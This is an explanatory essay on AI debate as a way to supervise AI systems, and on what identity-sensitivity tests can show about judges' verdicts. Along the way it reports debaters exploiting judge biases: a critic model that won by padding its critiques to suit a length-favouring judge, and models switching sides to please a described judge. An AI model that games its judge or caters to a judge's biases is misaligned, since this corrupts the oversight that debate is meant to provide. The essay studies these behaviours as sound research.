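# What identity-sensitivity tests cannot establish about AI debate verdicts

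## AI debate, its judges and the tests for identity influence

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The verdict is the judge's choice of debater, and therefore of answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems to give honest answers when the judge knows less than the debaters.

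The verdict determines what the AI systems learn, so researchers want to know what influences it besides the quality of the arguments. One possible influence is identity, meaning membership of a political, religious, ethnic or other social group that a person treats as part of who they are. An identity-sensitivity test is any procedure that looks for this influence in debate verdicts. The results are easiest to interpret when somebody already knows the right answer, and on many questions nobody does. Whether a state should allow assisted dying, for instance, depends partly on facts, such as how often doctors misjudge a prognosis, and partly on how much weight to give a person's control over their own death against the protection of life. Questions like this, whose answers depend on what matters and how much as well as on facts, are value questions.

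### How a debate works

The usual way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer. This fails when people cannot tell a good output from one that only looks good. Irving and colleagues wanted to help the judge by adding a second system, as capable as the first, that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes.

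In the simplest form of AI debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins, following a plain-language instruction. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

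Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if the first can think of nothing that would change the judge's mind again, it resigns. The debaters follow one line through a very large tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration for and against Bali. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed solution in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of computing time can handle the class of problems called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that includes perfect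 play in long board games. They say that this is only an analogy, and that experiments are needed to find out whether human judges are good enough.

The verdict then becomes the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems. The model played both the author of a solution and its critic, and a weaker model judged each exchange by casting eight separate votes. If six votes favoured the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

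Human judges would not have time for every debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. A habit that human judges share could therefore pass to that model and then to the debaters. The habit could persist after the debates end, since a trained system can answer without debating.

AI debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim, and their test of it was small. A judge model that saw six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

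Experiments with people need a baseline, because a judge might do better just from hearing an expert. The standard baseline is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a worst-case version of RLHF. A single AI adviser argues for one answer, and the experimenter assigns it the correct answer half of the time. The judge can question the adviser but hears no opponent. In the study, people answered questions about short stories they had not read. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 was the debater.

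In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model in experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical claims outside their expertise. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Measuring accuracy this way requires an answer key, which value questions lack.

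### Why it matters who judges

A debater rewarded for winning gains from whatever sways the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by researchers at OpenAI, makes this point and describes debate as an amplifier. Debate may help a biased judge reach better answers than they could alone, provided they are willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias. If the judge happily accepts statements that flatter the bias, the answers may get worse, because the best debating strategy is then to supply such statements.

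Kenton and colleagues saw this mechanism with a bias unrelated to identity. In early runs they set no word limit for the critic. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, and debate then held up better than training without an opponent, but they think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. The critic's answers grew longer without anyone specifying that the judge favoured length. If a judge favours arguments that sound like their own side, training could exploit that just as easily.

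There is some evidence that models already adjust to who is judging. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first asked four language models directly which side they took on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its side, and asked which position it would prefer to defend. The models frequently switched to the position that suited the judge, and switched far less often without the description. The experiment shows debaters catering to an audience, but it could not settle whether catering wins, because the judge was another language model instructed to stay objective rather than to play the person described.

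Group loyalties probably influence judges more on questions of value than on questions of fact. A factual dispute eventually reaches evidence the judge can check against the losing side's claim, such as the pixel in the digit game or a quotation from the story, but a dispute over what matters may offer nothing to check. The OpenAI researchers cite work by Graham and others that traces differing political views to the different weights people place on basic moral considerations. If that is right, a person's politics can affect both how they weigh the evidence and what they are weighing it for. How much stronger the influence is on value questions will vary with the topic and needs to be measured rather than assumed.

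Irving and colleagues raised doubts about this part of the proposal when they introduced it. They noted that one could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still be sceptical that it works for complex moral questions, where it is unclear whether anyone can persuade judges to give up a mistaken first sentiment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from later in 2018, lists two questions that experiments would have to answer: whether telling the truth is still easier than lying once statements are no longer easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

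### Four test designs

An identity effect is a measured difference in verdicts that is associated with the judge's identity or with an identity cue, whatever its cause. An identity cue is anything in a debate that signals which group a speaker or an answer belongs to. Researchers can look for identity effects in four main ways.

The most direct test is to show the same debates to judges from different groups and compare their verdicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to judge fact-checked claims about the disease. Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about seven points, from 64.2% to 71.1% for the mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for the sceptics. With consultancy, the mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while the sceptics'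 rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Rahman and colleagues grouped people by their beliefs about Covid-19, which overlap with political identity but are not the same.

A second design shows the same judges edited versions of a debate. The experimenter credits the same statistic to a progressive institute in one version and a conservative one in the other, or removes the source. The model for this design is a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés in reply to real job advertisements, randomly gave them white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, edited rhetoric instead of identity cues. They added devices such as jargon and padding to one side of debates about detective stories, sometimes the side accusing the real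 culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect. Across 369 judges, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Because the devices were tested on both sides, the truth of the accusation cannot explain the shift. The effect may be a different size in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only edited debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

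Mirrored questions reverse the politics of the case itself. One debate might ask whether a public university may cancel a left-wing speaker after threats of disorder, and its mirror would ask the same about a right-wing speaker under the same threats and rules. A judge who applies one principle should give the same answer to both. Irving and colleagues similarly suggested playing a debate twice with the order swapped, to address the advantage of speaking first or last. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models when the debaters spoke in sequence.

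The last design compares verdicts that judges reach under time pressure with those they reach after more time to think, or with those of a second set of judges who get longer. Time can matter a great deal on hard material. Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and that all readers with unlimited time got right. It is less clear whether more time also reduces the influence of a judge's existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure influenced people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they liked its conclusion, and one in which it did not.

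The tests all follow much the same logic. The experimenter varies something that should not matter, holds the question and the substance of the arguments fixed, and checks whether the verdict changes. If 60% of judges side with a debater in one version and 45% in the other, the effect is 15 percentage points. The experimenter assumes from the start that the varied feature should not matter, which hardly anyone would dispute for the name on a résumé. The quick-and-slow design fits this pattern less neatly, since extra thought is supposed to change some verdicts. There, the experimenter looks at whether the gap between groups closes as the judges take longer.

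### The assisted-dying example

The running example is an invented debate about whether a state should let terminally ill adults end their lives with a doctor's help. One AI debater argues yes and the other argues no. The judges are 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning people, and each gives a verdict for one debater.

In the first debate, the arguments include identity cues. The debater for yes cites campaigners whom judges associate with the left, and the debater for no cites churches and conservative legislators. In the second debate, the judges see the same question and arguments without those cues.

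| Invented figures | Left-leaning judges saying yes | Right-leaning judges saying yes | All judges saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First debate, with identity cues | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Second debate, cues removed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |

Comparing left-leaning with right-leaning judges gives an identity effect of 40 points in the first debate and none in the second. Comparing the two debates instead shows that removing the cues moved left-leaning judges 10 points towards yes and right-leaning judges 50 points. The overall result went from a tie to a four-to-one majority for yes. There is no known correct answer against which to score either result, and the 160 judges who agree in the second debate could still be wrong.

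## A verdict that ignores identity can still be wrong

A verdict is stable if it would have been the same with a judge from another group or with different identity cues in the debate, and correct if it picks the right answer. Identity-sensitivity tests measure stability, but the people who run them usually also want to know whether the verdicts are correct.

### Four combinations of stability and correctness

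A verdict can be correct or wrong whether or not identity influences it. Examples are easiest to find among problems with a known answer. In the experiment reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, people had to draw a causal conclusion from a difficult set of data. When the researchers presented the data as a study of a new treatment for skin rashes, people who were good with numbers did substantially better than people who were not. A rash treatment has no obvious political side, so someone who read the data correctly would probably have reached the same correct verdict with different politics.

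When the researchers presented the same data as a study of a gun control ban, the answers split along political lines and became even less accurate. People who misread the data because the correct reading favoured the other side gave verdicts that were both wrong and sensitive to identity.

A verdict can also be sensitive to identity and correct. In *Interpreting Politically-Charged Numerical Information*, participants solved several data problems and were more likely to get one right if the correct answer confirmed their political views. Some of those who answered correctly would therefore probably have answered wrongly if they had held the opposite views.

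A verdict can be stable and wrong. One cause is shared bias, an error that all the tested groups make in the same direction. In the assisted-dying debate, suppose the right answer is no, because the law would rely on doctors' predictions of how long patients have left, and these are often wrong. Suppose also that left-leaning and right-leaning judges both trust such predictions too much. Both groups would say yes at similar rates, with or without identity cues, so an identity-sensitivity test would find no effect even though most of the verdicts were wrong.

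### How a gap between groups sets a minimum error rate

If a debate has two possible answers and one of them is right for everyone, we can calculate how much a test result implies about error without knowing which answer is right.

Take two groups of equal size, and call the share of wrong verdicts in a group its error rate. If yes is right, a group's error rate is the share of its judges who said no. If no is right, it is the share who said yes. In both cases the two groups' error rates differ by exactly as much as their shares of yes verdicts. Call this gap g, and call the error rate of the more accurate group e. The other group's error rate is then e + g, and the average over all judges is

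average error = (e + e + g) / 2 = e + g/2.

The more accurate group's error rate, e, cannot be less than zero, so the average error rate is at least half the gap. The less accurate group cannot be wrong more than 100% of the time, so the average is also at most 100% minus half the gap.

An identity-sensitivity test measures g, the gap between the two groups' error rates, but not e, the overall error rate. A gap of 40 points means that at least 20% of the verdicts are wrong, but a gap of zero means only that both groups have the same error rate, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

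The table applies this to the assisted-dying example. Its last row changes the number of judges in each group but keeps their percentages the same.

| Invented figures | Gap | Minimum error implied by the gap | Error if yes is right | Error if no is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With identity cues (70% and 30% say yes) | 40 points | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Cues removed (80% and 80% say yes) | 0 points | 0% | 20% | 80% |
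| With identity cues, 150 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning judges | 40 points | 10% | 40% | 60% |

With the cues present, half the verdicts are wrong whichever answer is right. If "yes" is right, 30 left-leaning and 70 right-leaning judges got it wrong, and if "no" is right, the numbers swap. Removing the cues either reduced the error rate from 50% to 20% or raised it to 80%, depending on which answer is right. A researcher who looked only at the gap between the two groups would report the same improvement in both cases.

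The true error rate with cues is well above the 20% minimum from the gap, because even the more accurate group is wrong 30% of the time. The share of judges in the minority gives a minimum that is always at least as high and needs no information about groups. Whichever answer is right, the judges on one side are wrong, so the error rate can't be lower than that share, which is 50% in the debate with cues and 20% in the debate without them. The gap shows how the disagreement lines up with identity, but someone who has all the verdicts on a question learns nothing more from it about how many are wrong.

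When the groups differ in size, the less accurate group's share of the judges replaces the half, so the average error is e plus g times that share. Because the researcher does not know which group is less accurate, the minimum average error has to be calculated from the smaller group's share. With 150 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning judges, the minimum is a quarter of 40 points, or 10%. With only 10 right-leaning judges out of 200, the same gap would imply a minimum of 2%. So when most of a panel comes from one group, sharp disagreement with a small minority does not show that many verdicts are wrong.

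The calculation also works when one group judges two versions of a debate, as long as the same answer is right in both. Removing the cues raised the share of right-leaning judges voting yes from 30% to 80%, so at least 25% of their verdicts across the two versions were wrong. The calculation doesn't show whether the cues moved them away from the truth or hid it from them from the start.

### Comparing verdicts over many questions

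Legal scholars face a similar problem, since people often disagree about what the law requires in a given case. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, distinguishes how often judges would decide the same case differently, how often the law doesn't require a single result, and how often a decision conflicts with the result the law requires. He then works out what court records can establish about each.

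One of Fischman's examples uses the voting records of two US Supreme Court justices. Between the 2000 and 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. From these rates alone, Fischman calculates that they disagreed in at least 33% and at most 91% of cases. If every case had one right result, at least one justice was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate would be at least 16.5%.

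That minimum falls if some cases have no single right result, because judges can disagree on those without either being wrong. If 13% of the cases were like this and all of them were among the disagreements, the minimum would drop to 10%. At 33% it would be zero. Fischman therefore estimates a minimum error rate for each assumed share of cases without a unique result. Likewise, in debates, the larger the share of value questions that someone thinks have more than one acceptable answer, the less error an identity effect implies.

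Totals over many questions can also hide disagreement. Fischman imagines two judges who each decide for the plaintiff half the time. They may agree on every case, disagree on every case, or both be tossing coins. An identity-sensitivity test that pools its questions has the same problem. Suppose left-leaning judges say yes 80% of the time on one question and 40% on another, while right-leaning judges do the reverse. Each group says yes 60% of the time overall, so the pooled gap is zero even though the groups differ by 40 points on each question. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the gap for each question before combining the results.

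Disagreement can be much larger than a simple comparison suggests. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, estimates disagreement between decision-makers at no less than 17% of all appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods. The average approval rate was only 14%. Equal approval rates would have been weak evidence that the judges agreed.

### Evidence of shared errors

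Researchers have measured how often AI models make stable errors, which matters for debate because AI judges may give most of the verdicts. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and financial calculations, all with known answers. They altered each question in up to ten ways, for example by reordering the options, paraphrasing the question, translating it or adding irrelevant text. They checked whether each model's answer stayed the same and whether it was right.

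Among the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the altered versions. In more than three quarters of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common, 3.54 times as many as Zhang and colleagues would expect if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap probably comes from questions that almost anyone would get wrong, but a second model from a different company was still a poor check on the first.

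Consistency was still a useful sign of correctness. The counts imply that about 6% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the inconsistent ones. Most errors were among the consistent answers because the models answered consistently about nine times in ten. How much evidence consistency provides depends on how often the judges are right, and these models got about 91% of the items right. If judges mostly share a mistake on some question, their most stable verdicts will tend to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested rewordings rather than changes of identity, and only in finance, so their percentages may not carry over to debates about values.

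People can share mistakes too. In the detective debates by Liu and colleagues, judges' accuracy varied greatly between the four stories. The participants lived in 35 countries, yet among judges who explained their verdicts, only 29% were right about a missing briefcase, compared with 72% about a missing quarterback. One likely contributor was a preference for whoever spoke first. Across the study, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the briefcase story, the debater accusing the innocent suspect always spoke first. If judges of every political and religious group have this preference, comparing the groups will not reveal it.

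Adding more judges can make a shared error worse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each judge is slightly better than chance, and less accurate if each is slightly worse. If 101 judges each have an independent 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Judges from different groups may then agree by a wide margin, but their agreement would be no reason to trust the verdict.

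### What the name on a résumé can establish

The résumé experiment used as a model for editing identity cues has no answer key either. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls the experiment's source of truth partial: most people would agree that the name should not affect the answer, even if they have no idea whom the employer should hire.

Suppose an employer would call an applicant back under one name and reject the same applicant under another. If the name should not matter, at least one of those decisions is wrong, and the experimenter can know this without assessing the résumé. But the comparison does not show which decision is wrong. The applicant may be qualified, in which case the rejection was a mistake, or unqualified, in which case the callback was.

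We can conclude much less about an employer who responds identically to résumés that differ only in the applicant's name than about one who responds differently. The employer might read every résumé carefully, reject everyone who went to an unfamiliar college, or call back every applicant without reading anything. Similarly, a debate judge who always picks the first speaker would pass every identity-sensitivity test while ignoring the arguments, because changing the judge's politics or the identity cues would never change the verdict.

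The OpenAI researchers suggested adding a few steps of debate to the résumé question. An argument against a candidate based on their name might sound so obviously racist that it would discourage some judges from discriminating. But the researchers point out that debate judges would know they were part of a study, unlike the employers in the original experiment. Judges who guess what the experimenter is looking for may avoid appearing prejudiced, so their verdicts could be more stable in the study than elsewhere.

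The reasoning behind the résumé experiment extends to other decisions that nobody can score. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for answers that break a rule correct answers must follow. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Whatever the real chances are, a lower figure for the group stage means that at least one forecast is wrong. They also found that GPT-3.5-turbo, when asked to make bail decisions, was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes.

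A single failed consistency check shows that a model has made an error, but passing does not show that its answers are correct. Fluri and colleagues note that most measures of fairness in machine learning likewise test whether a prediction stays the same across people or populations, not whether it is right. Identity-sensitivity tests apply the same kind of check to debate verdicts. They assume that the right answer stays the same when identity changes, and this assumption needs defending in each case.

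### Cases where identity may matter

The rule is easy to defend when an experimenter assigns a name at random, because the name then contains no information about the applicant. Other identity cues may be informative. If a debater credits a statistic to a campaign group that has published false figures before, the group's name is a reason to doubt the statistic, and a judge who becomes more sceptical on seeing it may be weighing the evidence sensibly. Removing the name would then also remove relevant evidence, so the two versions of the debate would no longer be equivalent in substance.

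A judge's own identity can matter because it may give them first-hand experience that bears on the question. In the assisted-dying debate, a disabled judge may know from experience how easily a doctor or relative can suggest that a life like theirs is not worth living. That judge could recognise a risk that other judges read about and dismiss. If disabled and non-disabled judges reach different verdicts, this knowledge may be part of the reason.

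The minimum error rate still holds when the gap between groups comes from first-hand experience, because if one answer is right for everyone, some judges got it wrong. But experience does affect what to do about the gap. Suppose 90% of judges with relevant experience reach the right verdict and 50% of an equally large group without it do. The gap is 40 points and the average error rate is 30%. A change to the debate that made the experienced judges as inaccurate as the others would close the gap but raise the error rate to 50%. It would be better to get the experience into the arguments, so that the other judges can use it.

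Fischman gives an even starker example, a court whose two judges are perfectly consistent because they decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent, but its average error rate falls from 100% to about 67%. An administrator trying to reduce disagreement would have reason to remove the only judge who decides correctly.

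The right answer to some questions may also differ between communities. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee who decides how much to give back. In one community, the right thing to do may be to return at least half, while another community may have a different norm. A judge who knows only one community's norm can be right about that community and wrong about another, so it matters which community the question is about.

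The minimum error rate no longer holds if the right answer depends on the judge's community. Suppose the right answer is yes for left-leaning judges and no for right-leaning ones, and 30% of each group is wrong when the cues are present. If 80% of each group answered yes once the cues were removed, 20% of left-leaning and 80% of right-leaning judges would be wrong. Removing the cues would eliminate the identity effect but raise the average error rate from 30% to 50%.

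The idea that the right answer differs between groups is more plausible for returning money in a game than for assisted dying. The debate in the example is about what a state should allow, and the same law applies to residents on both sides. Still, someone could argue that the two groups are entitled to different verdicts because they weigh control over one's death and protection of life differently. An experimenter who treats any gap as an error has rejected that view before seeing the results. Researchers should state this assumption when they design the test, because the verdicts cannot confirm it.

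### Separating influence from correctness when the culprit is known

When the correct answer is known, an experimenter can measure influence and correctness separately. Liu and colleagues did this with 68 debates about four detective stories. Four debates had no manipulation. In the other 64, one side used one of four rhetorical devices: tying its later arguments to facts stated early on, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon or padding its speeches. The side accusing the culprit used the device in half of these debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half.

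Each judge read one debate without seeing the original story and received an extra 50 cents for choosing the side that accused the real culprit. Liu and colleagues could score each verdict on whether it favoured the side using the device and whether it was correct. If they had always given the device to the debater accusing the innocent suspect, they would have seen only that it reduced accuracy, whereas always giving it to the other debater would have made persuasion look like better judgement.

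Side A always spoke first. Judges chose side A 66.9% of the time when it used a device and 49.7% of the time when side B used one. Half of that difference is the 8.6-point shift (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). Estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for an overall influence than for any particular device.

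In unmanipulated debates, 70.8% of judges chose side A, slightly more than when side A used a device. Only 72 judges saw these debates, so the figure is imprecise. It is unclear whether the devices helped the first speaker much or mainly helped the second speaker overcome the disadvantage of speaking second.

The counts give an accuracy of about 51% both with and without manipulation, because the devices pulled some judges towards the culprit and others towards the innocent suspect. If the devices had appeared only on the innocent suspect's side, the same influence would have lowered accuracy. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when manipulation changes individual verdicts, just as a verdict can be stable and still be wrong.

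The minimum error rate applies here too, with the two placements of the device as the two groups. The gap between them was 17.2 points, which implies that at least 8.6% of verdicts in the manipulated debates were wrong. The stories had solutions, so Liu and colleagues could measure the actual error rate, which was about 48%. Most of the errors had some other source, such as the difficulty of the stories or the advantage of speaking first, and would have remained even if the devices had no influence.

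Judges who resisted the devices were not noticeably better at finding the culprit. The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, versus 63% for other judges. Yet they were right about the culprit 52% of the time, versus 51% for the rest. The judges who spotted the device may have discounted the side using it even when that side was telling the truth. A judge trained to distrust arguments that appeal to their own group could make the same mistake.

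None of the devices was an appeal to identity, and Liu and colleagues did not compare verdicts by group, so the 8.6 points are not an estimate of an identity effect. A researcher could adapt the design to test for one by attributing first the true accusation and then the false one to a source the judges identify with. The closest the study came to showing an identity effect was a judge, reserved by their own account, who identified with one suspect's demeanour, admitted that this biased them, and chose the wrong side.

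## What a detected identity effect reveals about its cause

With identity cues present, left-leaning and right-leaning judges in the assisted-dying debate were 40 points apart. Each group may have been defending its own side, but other processes would produce the same gap, and they call for different remedies. If right-leaning judges said no because they doubted a debater's figures, better sources might change their verdicts, but there may be nothing for the experimenter to fix if they said no because they care more about protecting life.

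### Five possible causes

People usually attribute an identity effect to identity-protective reasoning, in which a judge weighs evidence to reach the conclusion their group favours. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that this can be rational for the person doing it. One citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can affect their standing among people who treat the issue as a sign of group membership. Kahan describes the process as unconscious, so it could also influence a judge in an anonymous study, where nobody they know would learn the verdict.

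The other possible causes don't require judges to want a particular verdict. Judges may have different prior beliefs, for instance about how often relatives pressure sick people. They may trust different sources, one giving more weight to a bishop and another to a patients' charity. They may agree on every fact but differ over how much a person's control over their own death matters. They may also be answering different questions, with one judge taking the assisted-dying question to ask whether the practice is ever acceptable, and another whether hospitals in their own state could run it safely. Groups can differ on average in any of these ways, and several can affect the same judge.

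### Opposite verdicts from the same argument

Prior beliefs alone can produce an identity effect. Suppose the verdict on assisted dying depends only on whether legal safeguards would protect patients from pressure. A hopeful judge thinks there is an 80% chance that they would, and a doubtful judge thinks there is a 20% chance. Each will say yes if they end up thinking the safeguards would more likely work than not.

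One debater then presents the record of a country with similar safeguards. Both judges think this record is three times as likely if safeguards work as if they don't. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, tells each judge to multiply their odds by it:

odds after the argument = odds before the argument × likelihood ratio.

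The hopeful judge starts with odds of 4 to 1 and ends with 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92. The doubtful judge starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43. Their verdicts are opposite, but both gave the argument the same weight, tripling their odds of yes. Neither reasoned badly about what they heard. If most left-leaning judges start out hopeful and most right-leaning judges start out doubtful, the experimenter will find an identity effect.

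A second, independent argument of the same strength would take the hopeful judge to 0.97 and the doubtful judge to 0.69, and both would say yes. An experimenter could lengthen the debate and see whether the gap closes. But a persistent gap would not prove that anyone was protecting their identity, because the judges' prior beliefs may be too strong for a few more arguments to overcome.

The gap can even widen while everyone treats the evidence fairly. Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study about whether humans are the main cause of climate change. All six think it favours that claim three to one. But two of the Republicans had read it before and their beliefs already reflect it, so rereading it does not change their minds. Before this reading, two Democrats and one Republican think the claim more likely true than false. Afterwards, all three Democrats do, but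 still only one Republican. Judges who have followed the assisted-dying controversy for years may also have heard most of a debate's arguments before.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* generalizes the problem. For any person whose wishes influence their beliefs, there could be another person with no such wishes who would hold identical beliefs after seeing any given evidence. Comparing how groups with different politics respond to information therefore cannot detect identity-protective reasoning. The paper also concludes that finding a Bayesian explanation for someone's beliefs is not meaningful evidence that they had no motive. The example of the hopeful and doubtful judges shows only that real judges who disagree might be reasoning well.

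### Why one verdict cannot separate the causes

The example assumed that both judges would say yes if the safeguards were more likely than not to work. That rule treats the harm from safeguards that fail as equal to the benefit from safeguards that work. A judge who thinks the harm would be three times the benefit should say yes only if the odds that they work are better than 3 to 1, a probability above 0.75.

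Whether a judge says yes therefore depends on their prior belief, the weight they give the argument and the probability they require. In the table below, three right-leaning judges each differ from the same left-leaning judge in one of these factors, and all three say no.

| Invented figures | Belief before | Weight given to the argument | Belief after | Belief needed for yes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
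| Left-leaning judge | 0.40 | 3 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Right-leaning judge with a lower prior belief | 0.20 | 3 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | No |
| Right-leaning judge who dismisses the argument | 0.40 | 1 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | No |
| Right-leaning judge who fears failure more | 0.40 | 3 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | No |

Asking judges for their beliefs before and after the debate would help tell these cases apart. The judge with the lower prior belief reports it at the start, the one who dismisses the argument reports no change, and the one who fears failure says no despite thinking that the safeguards will probably work. But the experimenter still would not know why a judge dismissed the argument. The judge might distrust its source, have heard it before or be protecting their identity. A judge who understood the question differently would be reporting beliefs about a different question.

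### What else changes when an experimenter swaps a label

Researchers often try to isolate the motive with an experiment. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examine the two standard designs. In Outcome Switching, the experimenter describes the same research methods as leading to a conclusion participants like or one they dislike. In Party Cues, the experimenter says the same information is backed by a source participants favour or one they oppose.

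Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often violate an assumption called excludability, which here means that the version a participant receives affects their reasoning only through their political motivation. If the version also affects something else, such as how plausible the conclusion or how reliable the source seems, the experimenter can't tell whether that or political motivation changed the participant's answer.

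In a well-known 1979 experiment, which Kahan discusses, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty short summaries of studies on whether it deters crime. They kept the methods constant and switched only the results. Participants rated the studies that matched their views as stronger. Someone who is confident that executions deter crime might reasonably suspect a mistake in a study that finds otherwise, just as most people would check a thermometer that showed a fever in someone who felt fine.

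The same problem arises when an experimenter swaps identity cues in a debate transcript. Suppose the debater arguing for yes cites a survey in which very few patients felt pressured. The experimenter credits the survey to a progressive institute in one version and a conservative institute in the other, and randomly assigns 100 right-leaning judges to each version. Forty judges say yes with the progressive institute, and 55 say yes with the conservative one.

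Random assignment gives the experimenter good reason to think that the label caused the 15-point difference, chance aside. To conclude that the cause was identity-protective reasoning, they must also assume that the label changed nothing else that matters, which is hard to defend. The label may change how competent the judges think the researchers are, or how surprising the result is, because a conservative institute has less to gain from reporting that assisted dying works well. It could also suggest that conservatives are divided on the issue, or lead some judges to think the debate is about a particular bill.

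Surprise and loyalty sometimes predict different results. If the conservative label works because the result is surprising, left-leaning judges should also say yes more often when they see it. If it works through loyalty, they should say yes less often or be unaffected. Testing both left-leaning and conservative judges would help distinguish the two explanations, although both could be true at once.

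Experiments with labels and sources have found several of these processes. In *Epistemic spillovers*, people preferred to hear from politically like-minded sources on an unrelated categorising task, and those sources influenced them more. The analysis suggests that participants wrongly believed these sources were better at the task, a mistake they could make even if they didn't care which answer was right. Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) gave people identical information about the likely result of the 2024 US presidential election and varied the source. How surprising the information was mattered more than the source's credibility.

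Judges can also rely on a label because they lack other information. In two large experiments, Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not. If the same holds for debates, identity labels should matter most when transcripts are short and give judges few facts. An experimenter who found a large effect there could attribute it to loyalty when the cause was a lack of information.

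### Kahan's design and the weight of identical evidence

Kahan proposed a way to deal with prior beliefs four years before Tappin and colleagues published their criticism. He suggested testing whether identity changes how much weight people give the same evidence, instead of comparing the beliefs they end up with. The experimenter shows everyone one piece of evidence, randomly varies whether it supports or threatens the viewer's identity, and compares how much weight different groups give it in each version.

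Kahan and colleagues used this design with a film of a protest. They told some participants that the protesters opposed abortion and others that the protesters were gay-rights advocates. Participants with opposing cultural outlooks who received the same description disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by, and so did participants with the same outlook who received different descriptions.

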